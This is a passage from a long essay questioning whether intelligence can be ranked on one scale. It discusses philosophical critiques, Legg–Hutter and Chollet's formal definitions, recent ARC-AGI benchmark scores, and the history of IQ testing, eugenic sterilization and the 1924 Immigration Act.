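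This reply is convincing, so the theorems don't refute the ordering claim. But it leaves too many possible rankings. Hedden and Nebel don't say which rule is right for any particular concept, and they allow that there may be no fact of the matter. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional adjectives* (2024) that a word often permits several ways of combining its dimensions, which makes comparisons vague. If "more intelligent" works like this, A is more intelligent than C because every permitted rule ranks A higher, but whether A is more intelligent than B has no definite answer unless something picks out one rule. A formal definition can fix the weights, and the makers of an AI index have to choose some, but others could reasonably have chosen different ones.

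### Chilson and Schwitzgebel against linear models

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply this worry to forecasts about AI. They reject what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on a single scale. AI systems supposedly climb this scale from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. The argument runs as follows:

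1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider.
2. The same being can be good at one kind of goal and hopeless at another. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a move on a chessboard in front of its camera.
3. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so intelligence has a great many dimensions.
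4. No way of sorting and weighting these dimensions is uniquely correct. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible Model Y will give a very different result.
5. Any single scale is therefore an arbitrary composite, and it loses a lot of information if the dimensions are only weakly correlated.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the yardstick doesn't help, because it favours the things our species happens to do well. People can't, for example, sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that a general ability lies behind performance in many domains. Such an ability would partly solve the problem by giving the scale something real to measure. They cite Howard Gardner and argue that IQ tests at best track one kind of capacity in one species.

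The argument also affects predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and intelligence grows exponentially. If levels of intelligence can't be put in a linear order, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

Claims of exponential growth also require more than an order. Something grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, which requires a ratio scale. Suppose an AI system's yearly scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If only their order means anything, we can relabel them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they then rise by the same amount each year.

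This doesn't make rapid change less likely. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could plot a quantity with a true zero, such as the number of experiments a system completes in a day. They could also predict that each generation of machines will beat the last at every task, a prediction that requires no scale.

Step 4, the central step in the argument, is right about minds like A and B but too strong as a claim about all comparisons. Any model that gives higher scores for better performance will rank A above C, even if its numbers differ from other models' numbers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

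Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about correlated abilities also apply less to people, whose test scores usually do correlate, than to other minds. The same correlations may not hold when we compare people with octopuses or AI systems, so doing well on one task may be a poor guide to the rest. They therefore warn against inferring broad ability from a machine's IQ score. They also think a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove that a person lacks it.

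### Size has many dimensions too

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper, pretends to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. According to this argument, any machine will be larger than humans on some of these measures and smaller on others, so predictions of larger machines are too ill-defined to be true or false. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

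A cargo ship is bigger than a person, and we can tell without choosing between height and weight. The parody is a good reply to anyone who argues that machines can't surpass human intelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. But it doesn't show that every pair of things can be ranked by size. A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, and which is bigger may depend on whether we want to see over a wall or squeeze through a gap.

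Size is also easier to measure with one number than intelligence is. Length, width and height share a unit, and we can multiply them to get a box's volume. We know of no such formula for reasoning, language and memory, so Garfinkel and colleagues leave most of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument unrefuted, including the point about arbitrary composites.

A mind that was better than every human at everything would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence in nearly this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so the ranking could depend on the weights, though often it won't. Suppose a machine is 2 points ahead of a person on 99 abilities and 2 points behind on one. The person ranks higher only if that one ability counts for more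 than the other 99 together. But if the machine is 50 points behind on that ability, the person ranks higher even if it has only 4% of the total weight.

The result also depends on how finely we divide up abilities. Adding an ability to the list can break dominance but never create it, so a critic who keeps looking may eventually find some task that people do better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such tasks to remain as long as AI systems are built differently from us. That is a prediction about future machines, which we can't test by reasoning about scales. A machine that dominated every human would rank above us under any positive weights, but we still couldn't say it was twice as intelligent.

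## Formal definitions that turn intelligence into a number

If no set of weights is uniquely correct, we can build the weights into the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a formula that gives one number to every possible agent, such as a person, a dog or a program. This makes the ordering claim true by definition, because any two numbers can be ranked. But the ranking means little unless the formula settles what the weights are.

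### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* defines an agent as anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but how to earn it depends on the environment. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another escaping a maze.

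Legg and Hutter's simplest example is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. The total reward in any environment can be at most 1, so the reward for a correct guess could be 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time and earn 0.5 on average. A better agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

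The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of these average rewards:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a trillion random coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain nearly the whole list.

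There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same kind of reasoning.

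The results are sensible in easy cases. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. A program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than the table-keeping program because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter were less sure about humans. They thought we might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because our brains are specialized for our own senses.

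### The choice of programming language can reverse the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for shuffling cards makes card games short to describe, while one with commands for drawing walls does the same for mazes. In the theory, an idealized computer called the reference machine takes the place of the language.

Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines assign them opposite complexities:

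| Environment | Reward of agent X | Reward of agent Y | K on machine 1 | Weight on machine 1 | K on machine 2 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Number puzzle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total for X** | | | | **0.525** | | **0.26** |
| **Total for Y** | | | | **0.500** | | **0.65** |

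On machine 1, X is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, Y is far more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter argue that K is nearly independent of the reference machine. We can always write a program that lets one machine imitate another, so switching machines increases K by at most the length of that program. They expect the program to be short for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so small differences matter. Although K changes by at most 2 bits in the table, an imitation program of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

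They also considered letting the tester choose how much rewards in the distant future count, but rejected this because they wanted a single definition rather than a range. They still have a range, because their definition depends on the choice of reference machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, using the weights from a reference machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine, but if the machines differ, it can score almost as low as possible.

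To construct such a case, Leike and Hutter choose a fixed routine and give a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts with these weights will follow the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that departing is safe, because testing this looks too dangerous. If the routine is a bad one, AIXI scores badly on the original measure. Any routine that a program can carry out, even doing nothing, can come close to the top score if the measure itself uses a machine rigged for that routine.

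Nobody would choose such a machine to test real systems, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, so their result doesn't show that reasonable machines disagree this much. But researchers have no accepted way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones. We could allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short program, but then we'd have to choose the standard machine. X and Y also swapped places without any rigging. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, and I see no way to avoid the same conclusion about the score.

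### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well if we average over every possible problem, counting each equally. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples. People sometimes take these "no-free-lunch" theorems to mean that general intelligence is impossible.

A small example shows why the averages are equal. An agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and guesses the third. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for four of the eight possible strings: 000, 100, 011 and 111. The rule "say the opposite of the second digit" is right for the other four. Every rule is right for four strings because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

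So no agent can do better than another without some assumption about which problems are more likely or more important. Some agents can still do better than others in the world we live in, because it is full of patterns. If every string counts equally, most of what is counted is noise. Programs of 10 bits or fewer could produce at most about 1 in 500 of the million or so strings of 20 binary digits, and an agent that looks for patterns gains nothing from the rest.

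The theorems therefore don't refute Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight. They do imply that an agent's score depends heavily on the weights, so it matters whether Occam's razor can justify them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many different environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations has served science well, but that is evidence about our world, and the measure is supposed to be universal.

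Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, we can construct an environment that rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's. One mind can outscore another on a short list of abilities however we weight them. But when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, some environments favour even an agent that does nothing, so every ranking depends on the weights.

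### Why nobody can compute the score

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, no program could calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest one, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. However long we wait, some of those will still be running, and we have no general method for telling whether they will eventually produce the right output.

Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition rather than a test. Mathematicians likewise define random sequences, although no test can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. A real test can only sample some environments, and the testers have to choose a language for generating them, which brings back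 the problem of the reference machine.

### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to two agents that earn the same rewards, even if one learned from ten examples and the other had the answers built in. Chollet considers this a mistake because developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or practice to make a system very skilled at a task without making it any good at handling new situations. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the tasks go beyond that practice.

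In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope. Priors are whatever useful knowledge the system has at the start, and experience is what it gains from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond the practice material. If the test only repeats that material, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for passing.

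Suppose two systems learn a game to the same standard, with a skill value of 1, a generalization difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. One needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 1.1. The fast learner scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, and the slow learner scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

Chollet also measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can compute them exactly either, and they too depend on the reference machine. Someone also has to decide how valuable each skill is. But Chollet thinks any measure of intelligence depends on a scope of tasks, so he doesn't aim for a universal scale. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. This makes the measure more practical, but it favours what humans are good at, which was Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about using humans as the standard.

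One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that what people ordinarily mean by intelligence is just efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems right. Chollet's definition is close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. A 75-year-old judge who learns new software slowly but writes excellent legal opinions would do poorly by this definition, yet few people would call her unintelligent.

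### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to put this idea into practice. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve them without training. The test-makers keep some puzzles hidden so that developers can't train their systems on the answers.

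ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, says they pinpointed when AI reasoning systems arrived, in 2024. In 2025 the tests drew attention to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. Scores on the second version then rose quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the annual competition scored 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

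The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs on each level with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

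The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. With a different setup, it scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The setup still made a large difference in December:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning between moves |
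|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while in the other, the surrounding software also preserves its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard setup but by only 2.5 in the other, so even the gap between two models depends on the software around them. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. But a person playing these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher scores from the other setup may be the fairer comparison with humans.

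Zeng and colleagues went further and wrote software that makes a model describe each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Under Chollet's definition, some of that gain should not count as intelligence, because the researchers supplied part of the strategy in advance. The ARC score doesn't deduct it. The score counts the actions a system takes during a game, but not the knowledge its developers built in or the amount of training it had beforehand, so it captures only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

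A high ARC score also doesn't require broad ability. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC's second version. Chollet's definition can account for this by including many other tasks in its scope, which isn't possible in a test made up only of grid puzzles.

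ARC Prize says the series measures the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human. As models improve, the foundation designs new tests around what they still do badly. Percentages from different versions therefore aren't on the same scale, and a low score on a new version doesn't mean that AI has become less capable. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

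### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure the intelligence of AI models and measure their generality. They point out that models with higher ARC scores don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They argue that intelligence tests for AI rest on three assumptions:

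- Generality: a system should perform well across a broad range of tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks will remain a good test of ability.
- Realism: a hidden trait called intelligence explains the performance.

Realism is close to the common-cause claim. Dhar and colleagues want to keep generality and drop the other two. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes for all three sports. Another optimizes only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but Dhar and colleagues say that no such trait can capture the sports' conflicting demands.

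The example shows that an engineer can aim for broad performance without believing in a hidden trait, but it doesn't rule one out, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the third engineer fails. Their formal definition of realism also allows the trait to be a list of numbers, so a list with one skill level for each sport would satisfy it. Their doubts about stability are better supported, since ARC's designers have had to keep replacing their tests.

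Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's expected performance across tasks, where some tasks may be more likely to come up than others. This has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's formula, with the likelihood of each task in place of 2^(−K). The advantage is that a company could estimate these likelihoods from the work its staff do. But a hospital and a game studio would get different but equally correct numbers for the same model.

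They then argue that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only at the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails at easy ones. To tell such systems apart, they plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a system's successes spread across the range. Generality is now 1 divided by the spread. Suppose tasks range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10:

| System | Average success | Generality (1 ÷ spread) |
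|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 50% | 0.31 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 0.15 |
| Solves everything | 100% | 0.11 |

The measure works well for the two systems that average 50%. The one with the higher generality is more predictable, because a user who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system will solve it. But the perfect system comes last because its successes cover the whole range. Generality in this sense can't rank systems without the average, so someone choosing between them needs at least two numbers.

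## How single scores were used to rank and exclude people

Officials used psychologists' intelligence scores to help decide who could enter the United States and who could have children. Ranking minds by a single measurement is older than the IQ test, and an early version used skull measurements.

### Morton's skulls

The Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton collected human skulls and measured their capacity by filling them with pepper seed, and later with lead shot. In 1839 he reported an average of 87 cubic inches for his "Caucasian" skulls and 78 for his "Ethiopian" (African) ones. The two groups overlapped a great deal, since the largest African skull held 94 cubic inches and the smallest Caucasian one held 75.

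Winston (2020) writes in *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology* that Morton's work encouraged the belief that skull capacity went with intellectual capacity. Morton had no information about the intelligence of the people whose skulls he measured, and skull size also depends on sex and body size. Even among living people, brain volume is a poor guide to IQ. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between the two, so brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

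The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made Morton famous again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a popular history of attempts to rank people by intelligence. Gould noticed that when Morton switched from seed to shot, his average for African skulls rose more than his average for Caucasian skulls. Seed packs loosely, so someone who expected an African skull to be small might have filled it less firmly without realizing. Gould concluded that prejudice had probably distorted the measurements.

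*Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the long dispute that followed. In 2011 Jason Lewis and colleagues accused Gould of distorting the data himself. Michael Weisberg replied that their reanalysis was flawed and that Gould was mostly right. Other critics thought Morton's samples and records were too poor for any reanalysis to reveal his motives. In 2018 Paul Mitchell analysed Morton's unpublished measurements and concluded that Morton had collected his data accurately but interpreted it in a racist way.

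Mitchell's conclusion seems the most likely, and it makes the case more troubling than Gould's does, because it implies that more careful measurement would not have changed Morton's mind. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann obtained similar figures at about the same time and used them to argue for racial equality and against slavery.

### Galton, Wissler and the senses

In 1869 Francis Galton, the English scientist who later coined the word "eugenics" for improving human populations by selective breeding, ranked races by average ability and placed Black people two grades below Anglo-Saxons. He based this on his own travels and on white authors' judgements of what each group had achieved, without measuring anyone. He later tried to measure ability directly. He believed that sharp senses were a sign of high intelligence (Minton, 1998).

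In 1890 the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, no relation of Raymond Cattell, proposed ten tests, including grip strength, reaction time and how many letters a person could remember after hearing them once. In 1895 R. Meade Bache compared the reaction times of white, Black and Native American people and found that the white people were the slowest. He argued that quick automatic movements were typical of "lower races", rather than concluding that the white people were less intelligent.

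In 1901, Clark Wissler checked whether the tests were useful by comparing Columbia College students' results with their grades. He used the correlation coefficient, then a fairly new tool in psychology.

| Measures compared | Students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time and average grade | 227 | −0.02 |
| Speed at marking every letter A on a page, and average grade | 242 | −0.09 |
| Memory for a passage's meaning, and average grade | 86 | 0.19 |
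| Latin and mathematics grades | 228 | 0.58 |
| Latin and Greek grades | 121 | 0.75 |
| Gymnasium grade and average grade | 119 | 0.53 |

The gymnasium grade, which mostly reflected attendance, was a much better predictor of academic success than reaction time. Wissler also averaged each student's test results into a single score, which had no appreciable correlation with academic grades either. He wrote that if his results were final, we would have to think of a person as the sum of a vast number of small, separate abilities. Godfrey Thomson built a theory on much the same idea 15 years later.

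Wissler probably underestimated the connection. His subjects were all students at one college, so they varied less than the general population, and short tests of this kind are unreliable. Troche and colleagues later found that reaction times were related to g. But Wissler had good reason to conclude that a college would learn very little about a student from these tests.

### Binet's warnings

Alfred Binet had more success by testing judgement instead of the senses. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), he limited his scale to finding out a child's present state. He made no prediction about the child's future and left open whether a backward child could improve. He also warned examiners against recording only the result and not observing how the child behaved.

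Four years later he was more forceful, protesting against the "brutal pessimism" of treating a person's intelligence as a fixed quantity (quoted in Today in Science History). He also regretted that teachers lost interest in pupils of low intelligence because they assumed those pupils would stay that way (quoted in The Hechinger Report).

Binet's 1905 paper was less consistent than his later admirers suggest. He denied that his scale was a true measure of intelligence but added that for practical purposes it was equivalent to one. He also believed that his tests separated a child's "natural intelligence" from the effects of schooling because they involved no reading or writing. He probably overestimated how well they did this, and a reader who thought intelligence was inborn could have found support in the paper.

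### Goddard's grades and Ellis Island

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey school for "feeble-minded" children, brought the scale to the United States. In 1910 he introduced three grades for adults, using what were then technical terms. The Eugenics Archive, a Canadian history project, lists them by mental age: up to 3 for an "idiot", 3 to 7 for an "imbecile", and 8 to 12 for a "moron". Goddard invented the last grade for people who could pass as normal, which he considered dangerous. He thought feeble-mindedness was hereditary and caused much of society's poverty and crime, and he wanted to use mass testing to find people who had it and put them in institutions.

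In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months testing immigrants at Ellis Island, mostly through interpreters. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) reports that government doctors had already removed everyone they recognized as mentally defective, and that Goddard's staff then removed those who were obviously intelligent. That left 152 "average immigrants", who were Jewish, Hungarian, Italian or Russian.

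In the group that Goddard analysed first, 25 of the 30 adults scored as feeble-minded. (The Survey calls them Russians, but the number matches the Jewish group once five children are excluded.) Goddard found this hard to believe, so he made a new scale using only the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed. On this scale, about 40% still scored as feeble-minded. One of the questions he dropped asked for definitions of common words, and about 60% of the immigrants had answered it only with the object's use, for example that a horse is "to ride".

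Changing the scale halved the number of people classed as "feeble-minded", although the people themselves were the same. Goddard nevertheless thought the easier standard was probably too lenient for future citizens. He acknowledged that his figures did not apply to all immigrants, but others dropped this qualification. The caption of Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, a photograph in a modern textbook, lists 80% of Hungarians, 79% of Italians and 87% of Russians as "feeble-minded", without mentioning how Goddard's staff had chosen these immigrants.

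Two years later the school tried to trace 50 of the immigrants. It found two and heard about three more, and all five seemed to be doing well. Five people are too few to refute Goddard, but they were the only evidence of how the people he had classified lived. Meanwhile, deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the previous five years. They rose from a low base, because officials turned away only about 2% of arrivals for any medical or mental reason, according to Schlenoff's *Challenging the Immigrant*.

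Lewis Terman, who also adapted Binet's scale, was more explicit about race. Winston quotes his 1916 prediction that researchers would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence" that culture could not remove. Terman wanted to put Mexican and Black children in special classes that taught practical rather than abstract lessons.

### The Army tests

When the United States entered the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes organized the testing of about 1.7 million recruits. Men who could read English took a written test called Army Alpha. Those who couldn't, or who did very badly on Alpha, were supposed to take Army Beta, which examiners explained mainly by gesture. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took Beta. Its seven tests included tracing mazes, counting cubes in drawings, continuing patterns of Xs and Os, and drawing the missing parts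 of pictures. Examiners added up the scores and converted the total to a rating between A and D−.

The ratings had little effect on most soldiers. Some officers ignored them, and others used them to balance ability across their units. Psychologists were supposed to examine the lowest scorers individually. The Army discharged 0.50% of the men tested, sent 0.64% to units that did mainly manual labour, and placed 0.61% in battalions meant to make them fit for regular duty. Warne and colleagues report that the Army rejected nobody because of a test score alone.

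The Army test results had more influence after the war than during it. The most alarming result, according to Gould's account as reproduced in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*, was that the average white American adult had a mental age of 13, just above Goddard's limit for a moron. *Is America Feeble-minded?* (English, 1922) reports that a writer in The Atlantic Monthly asked whether democracy could survive when 22% of citizens were of "inferior intelligence".

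The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that this conclusion rested on a standard that was too high. The Army psychologists were using a scale on which a normal adult had a mental age of 16, a figure Terman had set with a much smaller group. If a large and fairly representative sample of adults averages 13, then 13 is the normal adult level on that scale.

### Was Gould fair to Army Beta?

Gould thought it was ludicrous to believe that Beta measured intelligence. He argued that frightened and confused recruits, many of them recent immigrants, had to rush through questions about things like bowling alleys and tennis nets. He also gave the test to 53 Harvard students, and most ran out of time on three of the seven parts.

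Warne and colleagues checked this against the Army's own reports and found several errors. Men who had lived in the United States for less than five years made up only 10 to 12% of those who took Beta. The psychologists had tried longer time limits but shortened them because they made the test too easy. Gould also quoted the "chief tester" at one camp as saying that the results were untrustworthy because men at the back couldn't hear. But the complaint came from a commanding officer who had done no testing, and his report was the only unfavourable one among those of 14 officers.

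Warne and colleagues also gave Beta to 205 psychology students at a university that admits almost all applicants. They published their analysis plan in advance because they already had a low opinion of Gould's book. Scores on the seven parts all correlated positively with one another, though three of the 21 correlations were too small to rule out chance. The total score correlated 0.38 with the students' college entrance scores and 0.14 with their college grades, and its reliability was only 0.49. A one-factor model fitted the scores as well as a model with a separate factor for the parts that used written numbers.

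The factor analysis is weak evidence, because positively correlated tests always produce a general factor. The Army's own figures are more convincing. Its Beta test correlated 0.73 with Terman's individual test, and it also correlated with officers' ratings of their men. These correlations are enough to reject Gould's claim that the test measured nothing worth calling intelligence. His quotation about the camp was also wrong.

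However, a test can rank people reasonably well within one group and still mislead about the difference between groups. To compare groups, psychologists need measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. Results from students in 2019, nearly 90% of them white Americans, can't show whether Beta met this condition for a farm worker from Poland and a clerk from Ohio. One examiner remembered recruits who had never held a pencil.

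### Brigham's ranking and its retraction

In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army testing programme, used soldiers' scores to compare races. He divided Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races and used a soldier's country of birth as a guide to his race. Men born in England, Scotland, Holland, Germany and Denmark had higher average scores than men born in Turkey, Greece, Russia, Italy and Poland, and Black Americans had the lowest average. Brigham concluded that people with more Nordic blood were more intelligent and that immigration was making the country less intelligent. In a passage quoted in *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984), he described racial mixing as an even worse danger for America than for Europe.

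In the Army's own data, immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, as one would expect if experience of English and of American life helped on the tests. Brigham thought instead that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. Yerkes's report had left the question open, noting, for example, that successful immigrants might be more likely to stay.

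Warne and colleagues defend Beta with a comparison that also weakens Brigham's argument. Among white draftees with only a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born. Among those who had finished eighth grade, the native-born led on Beta by just 1.9 points out of 118. These figures aren't broken down by nationality, but they suggest that much of the difference in scores between immigrants and other Americans was associated with schooling.

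Black critics objected at once. Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* reprints an article by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois about a study that compared 4,730 Black recruits from Louisiana and Mississippi with 28,052 white recruits from Illinois. An education official at Columbia University used the study to recommend training most Black pupils to be waiters and porters. The groups had gone to very different schools. South Carolina, for instance, spent $14.79 per white pupil and $1.68 per Black pupil in 1913. In 1935 the psychologist Otto Klineberg showed that Black recruits from four northern states had scored slightly higher than white recruits from four southern ones. Better schools and living conditions in the North are probably the best explanation, since Winston reports that migration by the most able could not account for the result.

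Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, six years after the Immigration Act passed, and wrote that his own study was "without foundation". He thought that tests in English could not fairly compare people who had grown up with different languages. He also argued that the parts of Alpha did not all measure the same thing, so their scores should not be added together, let alone combined with Beta scores on one scale as he had done.

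### Institutions and sterilization

Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, and many states followed. Supporters of these laws believed that feeble-mindedness was inherited and that people with it were having too many children. Virginia tested its law in court with the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman whose foster family had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that a relative of the family had raped her.

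The institution reported a mental age of nine for Buck and just under eight for her mother, who lived there too. A social worker thought Buck's baby, then about seven months old, looked "not quite normal". In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's score made her a "moron" on Goddard's scale, not an "imbecile". Her daughter, Vivian, later made the honour roll at school before dying of an illness at eight.

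By 1964, authorities in the United States had sterilized about 60,000 people, more than half of them for supposed mental inferiority, according to the Eugenics Archive. The boards that ordered these operations were supposed to rely on IQ tests as independent evidence. In Alberta and British Columbia, where Canadian boards worked under similar laws, about a third of the diagnoses were made without a test. Alberta's board approved 99% of its 4,785 cases and spent an average of 13 minutes on each, so it probably used scores more to justify its decisions than to make them.

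### The Immigration Act of 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 limited immigration from each European country to 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890. Congress chose that year because most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived later. Italy's yearly quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000.

Gould claimed that supporters of the law constantly cited the Army tests in Congress. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein checked the record in 1983 and concluded that Congress had taken almost no notice of intelligence testing. Warne and colleagues agree and list Gould's treatment of this among his errors.

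Winston takes a position in between. No psychologist testified, but the law's author, Congressman Albert Johnson, knew Brigham's work well. Johnson's committee also heard from Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist, whose evidence included six pages about the Army results. In *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, Laughlin told the committee that tests like Alpha and Beta would select immigrants better than the existing reading test, which had kept out 1,249 people in the year to June 1922. Officials had barred only 112 people as mentally defective that year.

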